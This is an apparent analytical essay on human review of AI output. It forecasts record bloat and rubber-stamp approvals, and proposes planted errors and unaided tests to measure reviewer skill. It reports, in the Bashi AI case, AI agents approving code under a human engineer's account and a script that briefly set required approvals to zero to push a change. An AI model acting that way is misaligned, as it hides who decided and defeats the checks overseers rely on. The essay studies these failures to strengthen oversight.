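If AI oversight develops as American medical notes did, it will produce long records, hurried signatures and forms that remain in use after the rules that required them are gone. But AI oversight differs from medical record-keeping in who writes the record, who reads it and what depends on it. Some of these differences should make the outcome better and others worse.

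### How good is the comparison with medicine?

Doctors had to type their notes, paste them or fill in templates, whereas the EU's logging rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, leaves most of the record-keeping to software. But automatic logging also removes a limit on the record's length, because nobody has to write it. The log records a reviewer's click but not her reasons, so an auditor who wants those must still ask her.

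An automatic log may not show who made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that was preparing for an outside audit of its controls. Each change to the main version of its software needed approval from someone other than its author. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes, excluding routine automatic updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, who had kept no record of which decisions the agent had made.

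Payment should encourage long records less than it does in medicine. American doctors could earn more for fuller notes, but an employer will earn nothing extra for a longer AI log. It can still lose money through a fine or a lost client if its records are too thin. Bashi AI was preparing for its audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. A company preparing for such an audit can stop adding evidence once it has enough to pass, so padding is most likely while nobody knows how much is enough. The difference largely disappears when AI is used in medicine, since a note drafted by an AI scribe still supports a bill.

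Bloat should do less harm in AI logs than in medical notes, because a bloated note gets in the way of the next doctor, while few people will need an AI log to do their jobs. But with so few people relying on the logs, errors in them may survive longer. Code reviews are closer to medical notes, because programmers read them to understand why a colleague changed something.

Blame is likely to make matters worse, because people who review AI output are held responsible for work a machine did. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A reviewer who can't do much about the output can still improve the evidence that she checked it. Legal uncertainty adds to the incentive to do so, and Guo and colleagues list liability among the unresolved questions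 about AI-drafted medical notes.

Changing oversight rules quickly gives bad habits less time to take hold, but it also leaves companies unsure what will satisfy an inspector, which tends to produce extra paperwork. Medicare kept its counts for office visits for a quarter of a century, so doctors trained under them and hospitals built them into software. The European Union, by contrast, amended its rules for high-risk AI before they applied, after finding the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The amendments delay the rules, simplify the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and let all small and medium-sized providers use a lighter form of quality management.

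Perhaps the most important difference is that software can now do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's programming agent, which used to ask for permission before running many commands. The researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session the testers blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more requests only about 5%.

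The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, but these reasons probably don't explain all of such a large gap. The result may not carry over to other kinds of review, though, because software can recognise a command that deletes a database much more easily than an unfair hiring decision. In open-source programming, software already does much of the reviewing. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), software alone reviewed 57.6% of the AI-written changes that received any review, and people alone reviewed 8.1%.

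### Seven forecasts

The forecasts in the table are inferences from the evidence on medicine, other audited work and early AI use. None of the works cited makes them in this form, and the percentages are rough judgments of how likely each forecast is to be right. The forecasts cover organisations where a law, a contract or the employer requires people to check AI output. Each date refers to the end of that year.

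| Forecast | Confidence | Date | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first two years of a requirement, the written record of each check grows by at least a quarter and repeats more earlier text | 65% | 2030 | In a large sample of employers, records grow by less or do not become more repetitive |
| AI drafts most of the written reasons that reviewers sign | 85% | 2028 | Editing logs from a range of employers show that people compose most of the text |
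| Where people must approve every routine output, time per item falls within a year and approvals stay above 90% | 80% | 2028 | Time on comparable items holds steady, or reviewers reject at least 10% |
| Routine work moves into logged channels, but at least a tenth of staff regularly use AI outside them | 65% | 2028 | Routine work does not move, or anonymous surveys find that fewer than a tenth of staff do this |
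| Most large EU deployers of high-risk AI have at least one job devoted mainly to AI compliance | 85% | 2028 | A representative survey finds such jobs at half of them or fewer |
| When a recording requirement ends, the records shrink by less than a tenth within a year | 65% | 2031 | Records shrink by a tenth or more at most affected employers |
| People who mainly check AI output become worse at the task itself than similar colleagues who still do it | 50% | 2031 | A comparison over at least two years finds no meaningful difference, or the reverse |

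### Longer records, written by software

Sensible safeguards can lengthen records with approvals that take little thought. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled an approval whenever someone changed the code afterwards, to prevent people from slipping in unreviewed code. This happened 106 times in less than three weeks, and in 29 cases the only change was an update to match the main version of the software. Reviewers then had to approve the code again, which one engineer described as "close to zero effort" when nothing relevant had changed.

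People who care about oversight also want fuller records. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, posted on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asked whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen and whether intervention had been possible. Another participant proposed a structured record of each decision's subject, intent, limits and reasons. These are the opinions of a few people. Each request is reasonable by itself, but many of the requests that made medical notes longer were reasonable too.

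Repetition is harder to predict than length. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 14 American emergency departments, 9.4% of notes written with an AI scribe contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and did so for fewer than one note in ten, so the two sets of notes may have covered different kinds of visit. A scribe that composes new text each time could also repeat the same content in different words, which a word-for-word comparison would miss.

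A safer prediction is that AI will write the justifications. One engineer at Bashi AI already had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and the text before posting it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited, although editing data existed for only 960 of 7,545 notes. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

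The engineer's method can be careful and honest, but Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss the same things the agent missed.

Software may also prepare the evidence for auditors. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) built agents that read a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire, identify gaps and recommend fixes. In a test on 41 answers about nine AI systems, the program made no mistakes in judging whether the answers met the requirement to keep logs for six months. However, it did not check the logs themselves. If another AI had written the answers, a company could pass without anyone having looked at the system.

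### Faster approvals

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People who work with AI therefore do not always approve its work automatically, and the forecast covers only rules that make people approve every routine output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such approval can become reflexive long before a failure reveals it.

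The best evidence of reviewers changing over time comes from open-source programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern but uses the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

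Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the AI's code had improved, and better code would justify more approvals. They also had no direct measure of reading time. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of the wait was probably time in a queue. Even the latest approval rate was far from uniform.

Other studies suggest that people are reviewing AI-written code more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that no person had reviewed over 50% of accepted AI-written changes in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

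Part of the disagreement depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code received more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether they counted the person who instructed the agent as a reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

An employee who has to approve 300 outputs by noon cannot ignore one or leave it for somebody else, as open-source reviewers usually can with a code change. We can therefore be fairly confident in the forecast for compulsory approvals, even though the evidence on code review is mixed.

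### Where the work goes, and who keeps the evidence

Anthropic's employees moved discussions into channels that agents could read because this made the agents more useful, and other companies will have the same reason to do so. But interruptions and fear of blame give people a reason to avoid oversight. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

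Agents can also get around the controls. Agents at Bashi AI used Manji's account, which could change the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, added one change to the software and restored the rule ten seconds later. The company stopped suspending the rule in October, but the case shows how easily people or agents can bypass a check on their work when they also control the check. The forecast's figure of a tenth is partly a guess, since people who avoid logs are hard to count.

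Specialist jobs are easier to predict because oversight involves several kinds of work. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. Large employers will probably create compliance posts and leave existing staff to check individual reports. McClune expects the overseer to be a current employee or a former one who returns as a contractor. Small companies may not create any new posts, especially as the EU's amendments simplify their documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

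### After a rule ends

Most American medical notes remained lengthy even after Medicare stopped counting their contents. AI could weaken this inertia elsewhere, because a company can have an agent rewrite hundreds of templates in an afternoon. But someone still has to decide that the old text is unnecessary. Compliance staff have little to gain from deleting it, and would look careless if an auditor later asked for it.

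The EU's recent amendments do not test this forecast, since most employers had not yet formed habits under the high-risk rules. A fair test would involve dropping a requirement that people have followed for at least a year. If nobody does this in time to measure the result by 2031, the forecast will remain untested.

### Why the forecast about judgment is the weakest

The evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI is mixed. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. Experiments with learners point more clearly to a loss, but they were short. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that the tasks easiest to hand over to AI are often the ones through which junior staff develop tacit judgment. This is plausible, but it comes from a workshop rather than from measurements of skill.

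People may also gain one skill while losing another. At Bashi AI, an engineer's effort had moved "away from reading code and more towards decisions", such as whether to block a change or follow it up later. After two years, such an engineer might write worse code but be better at spotting an agent's mistakes.

Even if people do become less skilled at working without AI, the cause may be their use of AI rather than the oversight requirement. There is perhaps a one in four chance that requiring people to prove they checked the AI's work measurably adds to the loss of skill, and the requirement could even slow that loss.

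### The case for optimism

An optimist could say that the medical comparison applies only when people type the records themselves. When software keeps the log, reviewers lose no time to it. If auditors then judge results, such as how many faults reach customers, employees gain nothing by ticking boxes. The organisation can also use the detailed, searchable log to find out why something went wrong and prevent a recurrence.

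Bashi AI supports part of this argument. Manji used GitHub's records to recheck whether each change had a valid approval and had passed its tests beforehand. Checking all 786 changes in the study took only about a thousand automatic queries and no forms, so the company could repeat it regularly. The records showed that a script had logged four changes as passing their tests when they had not, and the company has since corrected the script. Anthropic similarly found from its own data that people were approving almost everything, and made automated checks the default for many users.

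But a log that requires no typing can still change how people work. In December 2017, the US began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry devices that automatically record drivers' hours, to reduce accidents caused by fatigue. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes a study that compared small trucking companies with eight large ones that had installed the devices earlier. Companies with a single truck committed 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours, but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding. Crashes among small companies did not fall. The researchers suggest that drivers hurried to cover more miles, and so earn more, within their monitored hours.

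One data firm's chief executive disagreed. He had found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry, according to CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. But an industry-wide figure doesn't separate the companies that had to change from those that already had the devices, so the researchers' comparison is better evidence of the rule's effect. A recruiter could respond to a log much as the drivers did. If it records how long she keeps each CV open, she might leave every CV on the screen for a minute and make up the time by not calling referees.

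Auditing outcomes would help here, because auditors can count a crash whether or not a device recorded what led to it. This works best when outcomes are frequent and visible. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Serious crashes are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that a driver is safe.

People can learn from logs only if they read them before they are deleted. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, and even the surviving transcripts did not show whether Manji or an agent had decided on an approval. The optimistic case is therefore stronger for faults in machines and controls, where the log contains most of the relevant facts, than for human judgment, which the log mostly leaves out.

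### Rules that would change the forecasts

A rule that counts approvals can produce approvals that add nothing. At Bashi AI, most of the agent-submitted approvals came from a script that approved changes once they passed their tests, which the company already required them to do. One engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone fixed a particular problem. Both went ahead without the fix because GitHub counted the conditional approvals like any others. If clients judged the company by the faults that reached them, it would have more reason to make sure the problem was fixed. Under such a rule, confidence in the forecast of near-uniform approvals might fall from 80% to about 60%. The rule would also need to protect people who report faults, or companies might stop looking for faults.

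*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used a model to show that sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose a reviewer has 150 minutes for 300 outputs, nine of which contain serious errors. If she spends 30 seconds on each and notices 15% of the errors, she will catch one or two. If she instead spends five minutes on each of 30 outputs and notices 90% of the errors in them, the result depends on how her employer picks the 30. A random sample would contain about one error, so she would catch fewer than before. If software could pick 30 outputs that included six of the errors, she would catch about five.

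A random sample still helps to estimate how often the system goes wrong and to find errors the software isn't designed to detect. So the employer could have her check mostly suspicious outputs and a few random ones. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping stronger human authority where errors are hard to spot, hard to reverse or very harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing an agent's plan before the agent starts work. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people take this kind of review more seriously.

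Keeping separate records for separate readers, as one forum commenter proposed for medical notes, would make the written record less likely to grow. A machine can record for the auditor which version of the software someone approved and when, so the reviewer only has to write a sentence or two for colleagues about her doubts. The auditor's record should also show who decided. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. This would show that a person had approved the change, though not that the person had thought about it.

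A requirement could protect people's unaided judgment by reserving some real work for them. In Wu and colleagues' example of a social survey, researchers design the questions and sort some of the answers themselves before an AI interviews people and processes the rest. This lets junior researchers practise the judgment they will later need to check the AI. Busy employers have a reason to cut this practice, so a rule would have to protect time for it. If employers widely protected that time, the forecast of declining skill would probably be wrong.

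Finally, a recording requirement could expire after, say, three years unless the regulator shows that someone has used the records to find or prevent a problem. This could remove a useful safeguard against rare disasters, which might not occur within three years, so the regulator should be able to count successful tests as well as real incidents. The employer's own forms and templates should expire at the same time, or they may outlast the rule, as they did in medicine.

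## Can these effects be detected early?

According to *Trends in Electronic Health Record Capabilities for Tracking Documentation Time* (2023), the share of American hospitals with figures from their software supplier on how long clinicians spent writing notes rose from 45% in 2017 to 69% by late 2021. The visit-coding rules had begun in 1995. Hospitals with these figures could track documentation time from then on, but they had no baseline, because nobody could go back and measure how the same doctors had worked before the rules or before electronic records.

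Researchers also mostly measured time and effort. Wang, West and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Documentation Burden in Healthcare*, found 135 articles on the subject and sorted the measures into 11 categories, including total time in the record, time spent on messages, work after hours and the software's usability. These measures made sense because the worry was mostly about exhausted doctors, but a doctor whose diagnoses were getting worse could have scored well on all 11. Note length is just as easy to measure, but it is no better a guide to a doctor's judgment.

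Even the measures of time and effort were weakly supported. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses* reviewed 35 studies. Only one set out to develop a measure of burden, and two tested proposed measures against direct observation.

An employer that introduces an AI oversight requirement in 2027 can still avoid both problems. It has to start measuring before the requirement takes effect, and to measure both how long people take and whether they catch errors.

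### What activity logs can show

When a clinician's click displays or changes patient data, the electronic health record logs the action, the time, the patient and the user, as *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* explains. US privacy law requires these logs so that hospitals can check who has looked at a patient's record, and researchers began using them later.

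*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies based on event logs, published between July 2019 and December 2021. These logs can show how often a doctor searched a record, the order in which she did things and which colleagues worked on the same patients, without relying on her memory or needing an observer to follow her.

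Time is harder to measure. During a three-minute gap between two clicks, the doctor may have been reading a note or may have left the room, and the researcher has to decide which to assume. Researchers also disagree about what counts as after-hours work. Rule and colleagues found seven time windows in use, so a doctor who writes notes from 5:30 to 7 pm does 90 minutes of after-hours work under one definition and none under another. Only eight of the 102 articles reported any validation of their measures.

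Logs also miss work away from the screen. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that emergency doctors may treat a patient without using the record, so the log underestimates the time they spend on each case. Researchers can check for these gaps by watching people work. For *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, researchers observed 101 visits to nine primary care doctors and used the times they recorded to refine the programs that interpreted the log.

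Even an accurate log records only behaviour. If two loan officers open an applicant's payslips and accept the AI's recommendation after two minutes, their logs are identical, even if only one of them considered the salary.

### Six warning signs

Employers can look for declining judgment in several ways, some of which use logs. The table shows what each measures and how it can mislead.

| Warning sign | What it measures | How it can mislead |
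|---|---|---|
| Review time compared with task complexity | Whether people slow down for harder items | Practice makes people faster, and an open file may be unread |
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject or change outputs | It falls if the AI improves or if reviewers stop looking |
| Requests for further evidence | Whether reviewers look beyond the output | The AI may now include the evidence, or people may open files without reading them |
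| Text redundancy | How much of a written reason repeats earlier ones | Similar cases can justify similar reasons, and AI can reword old ones |
| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Periodic unaided tests | What people can do without AI | People may try harder in a test than on an ordinary afternoon |

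Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. Very short times are the most informative. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word contract takes 20 minutes to read, so somebody who approves it after 40 seconds hasn't read most of it. Interpreting less extreme times requires comparing reviews of easy and hard items, and length is a poor guide to difficulty because AI can write ten pages about a simple case.

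Another proposed early sign is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It may change quickly, since doctors looked up fewer outside records on the same days that they had more to document. But an expert who asks for less may have learned which documents matter. It would be more worrying if she stopped asking even when the output left out something she needed.

Redundancy, which researchers calculated for medical notes by comparing each one with the last, works best for text that people write themselves. When AI drafts the reasons, an employer could instead measure how much reviewers change them, but that is also hard to interpret. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test an AI shopping assistant for harmful or faulty answers, both with and without the help of AI agents. With help, the average success rate of attempts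 to provoke a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. A measure of editing would have suggested that the audits were getting worse even though the success rate rose. Both measures could be partly right, because participants found more failures but may have thought less about each one.

Unaided tests measure ability more directly, but only if the test stays the same. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes the yearly exam that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gives American airport screeners. The share who passed on the first attempt dipped in 2010 and rose by a similar amount in 2015. TSA officials said the dip came when the agency's own staff replaced outside examiners and scored less flexibly. The pass rate rose after the TSA allowed practice runs and spread the exam over the year.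 An employer that saw only the scores might have concluded that its screeners had lost a skill and then recovered it.

### When the override rate halves

The override rate is probably the easiest of these signs to collect, but it can be dangerously ambiguous. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of an AI system's outputs one year and 5% the next. If they reject only outputs that contain errors, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. The drop could therefore mean that the AI made fewer errors or that reviewers caught a smaller share of them, and the override rate alone can't show which.

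| | AI outputs with errors | Errors that reviewers catch | Override rate | Missed errors, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Year two, if the AI improved | 6.25% | 80% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Year two, if the reviewers got worse | 12.5% | 40% | 5% | 7.5% |

Reviewers missed 250 errors per 10,000 outputs in year one and now miss either 125 or 750. The override rate has fallen to 5% in both cases, so a manager who sees that figure might credit the software supplier either way, and perhaps give each reviewer more to check.

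Real reviewers also reject some good outputs, which adds a third unknown. A reviewer who became less fussy about wording would override less often without missing any more errors.

Planting known errors in the outputs can help show whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have got worse. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in both years, the AI has probably improved, but if they catch 80 in the first year and 40 in the second, they have got worse. The employer could also ask an independent expert to recheck outputs that reviewers approved. This would reveal errors the reviewers missed, but if the AI had improved, the expert would have to read about 76 approved outputs to find one error. The expert might also overlook the same things as the reviewers.

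### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. The screener then has to inspect the image again with the fake item removed.

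Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real one, or about an 85% chance instead of 79% for a typical screener.

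How well screeners find fake threats gives some indication of how well they find real ones. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real ones, so an airport can't assume that someone who finds 90% of fake bombs would find 90% of real ones.

Some of the fakes look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport and found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. A bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. These flaws seem to have little effect on detection. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that removing fake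 items badly aligned with the rest of the bag would raise the share of missed fakes only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through other objects had no significant effect.

Familiarity may be a bigger problem. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years and eventually passed 90%. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of the images each year. High scores also made it harder to distinguish good screeners from very good ones, so a reasonably reliable comparison required 93 fake threats per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

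Tests like these can fail if nobody maintains them, as happened at American airports. GAO found that the TSA had switched off the fake images on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database. When an outside contractor repeated the covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. The TSA suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests, and several airports said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after the TSA discussed the results with local managers.

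Planted errors in AI output will often be harder to design than fake bombs, because experienced recruiters may disagree about whether a ranking is unfair, while nobody disputes that a bomb is a threat. An employer should therefore plant only errors that several experts independently agree on. It could take them from real mistakes that reviewers have caught. These look realistic, but they leave out the kinds of error that everyone has missed.

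### How many errors must an employer plant?

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of seeded errors it needs in each period:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80

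The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket reflects how much chance affects the results, and the last bracket is the size of the fall. If the employer plants one error in every 200 items, reviewers must review 16,000 items in each period. A recruiter who reviews 300 rankings a day would need almost 11 weeks, plus another 11 for the comparison period. Ten recruiters could finish each period's items in just over a week.

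Smaller changes cost much more to detect, as the table shows with rounded figures.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors per period | Items per period at one in 200 | Items per period at one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 58,000 | 14,500 |

The collapse to 40% in the override example would therefore show up fairly quickly. A slow decline of a few percentage points a year might not, at least in a small company.

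Planting more errors speeds up the test, but reviewers who expect an error in every 50 items may look harder than they otherwise would. Airports add fake threats partly for this reason, to keep screeners alert. The extra attention is useful if the employer keeps planting errors. If it plants them for only one month a year, the results may overstate how well people review in the other months.

Somebody also has to write the planted errors, and 80 of them at 15 minutes each take 20 hours. The software must stop any that a reviewer misses, because a mistake left in a payment or a medical record could do serious harm. Airports can show the bag again without the fake bomb, but an AI agent may already have acted on the approval.

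### A study that could start in January

The EU's duties for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027, which leaves time to collect baselines. A group of employers could recruit 30 teams that use the same AI system and already check its output. From January to March 2027, researchers would measure review times, overrides, requests for evidence and the written record, and plant errors in one of every 200 outputs. In April, ten randomly chosen teams would also have to document what they checked and why they accepted the output. Ten more would start in August, and the last ten in December with the EU duties. Until then, each team would keep using the AI without the documentation requirement.

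The staggered start helps rule out other causes. If every team's catch rate falls in June, the supplier may have released a new version of the software. If it falls in each group soon after that group's start date, the documentation requirement is the more likely cause.

If each team reviews 2,000 outputs a month, it will receive about ten planted errors. Between April and July, the teams with the requirement would receive 400 in total, and the others 800. That should be enough to detect a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on how similar the people within each team are.

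Everyone would also take an unaided test, both doing the task from scratch and finding errors in finished work, during the baseline period and every six months afterwards. Researchers should report results for novices and experts separately, since a combined average could hide novices' failure to learn if experts keep their skills. They should use several equally hard versions of the test in random order, and examiners who don't know which team each person is on. Colleagues who still do the task without AI should take the test too, to help separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of using AI.

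Researchers would need to know what else changed over the same period. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each workflow that covers how people did the work beforehand, what the AI may do, who can overrule it, and the total effort, including checking and repairs. The record would show, for example, if a team's reviews became faster in the same month its manager hired two more people.

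After December 2027, few employers will want to run a high-risk system without proof of oversight. For a longer comparison, researchers could use teams with older, exempt systems or teams that use AI for work the Act does not class as high-risk. The baseline tests would show whether these teams started at a similar level.

### Gaming, surveillance and more work

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. A reviewer who knows what her employer measures can ask for documents she doesn't need, or reject a few harmless outputs to keep her override rate up. Planted errors are harder to game, because the best way to find them is to look for errors. But reviewers can still learn to recognise them or warn each other, as American screeners may have done. Employers should therefore keep replacing the planted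 errors and let outsiders run some of the tests.

Surveillance is an equally serious worry. In 2021, 79% of the American hospitals that could track documentation time used this data to monitor clinicians' performance or efficiency, about as many as used it to reduce the burden on clinicians. At many European airports, a screener who misses too many fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. This may be reasonable when a mistake could let a bomb onto an aircraft, but in most offices, people who fear for their jobs will put more effort into gaming the measure.

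Another reason not to judge individual reviewers is that reliable scores take a long time to collect. When a score has consequences for a person, researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 fake threats per screener at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. If people reviewing AI output were similar, someone who checked 300 items a day, with an error in one of every 200, would need about seven months to encounter 214 errors. An employer could get a useful result for a whole team much sooner.

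It would therefore be better to report results by team, delete individual scores after a fixed time and keep them out of pay and dismissal decisions. The first response to missed errors could be one that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, such as a break or a change of task. However, a team average can hide one person who approves everything. If a single missed error could kill someone, individual testing may be worth the intrusion, but the employer would have to plant many more errors to make it fair.

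These measures also add work to jobs that may already involve too much checking. The extra work can be small for reviewers. One planted error for every 200 items adds 0.5% to what they check, and two half-day tests a year take about another 0.5% of their time. Writing the errors and analysing the results will probably take more work, especially for a small company, which could share a set of errors with others in its industry. An employer could also free up time by dropping a record that nobody uses. An employer that can't find time to test whether its checks work has reason to doubt that it should spend so much time on them.

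### What could show within months, and what would take years

Attention can lapse within minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security work, cites a study in which airport screeners' detection of fake threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although little research shows how performance changes over longer periods. An office that plants enough errors could compare detection rates in the first and last hour of a shift within a few weeks.

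Longer records, repeated text, faster approvals and a large fall in the catch rate could all appear within three to six months. The study should still run for at least a year, because people may start out slow while they learn a new form, or careful because the rule is new. Researchers could therefore run a first test of several of the forecasts about records and approvals before the end of 2028.

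Loss of skill takes longer to establish. If experts' unaided scores fall after three months, the cause could be poor motivation or a busy season, as it may have been in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. A decline that continues through four tests over two years, and does not appear among colleagues who still do the task by hand, would be much better evidence of lost skill.

The effect on novices may take the longest to detect. A test can show within a year that new recruits are learning more slowly than earlier ones did, but not whether they will catch up. That may become clear only when they have to handle unusual cases alone or supervise others, perhaps three to five years later. Wu and colleagues therefore treat human control as something an employer can assess when it introduces a system, but learning and career progression as things it must measure repeatedly. The first unaided tests still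 need to take place in early 2027, even if the results will be most useful when compared with those of people who join in 2030.
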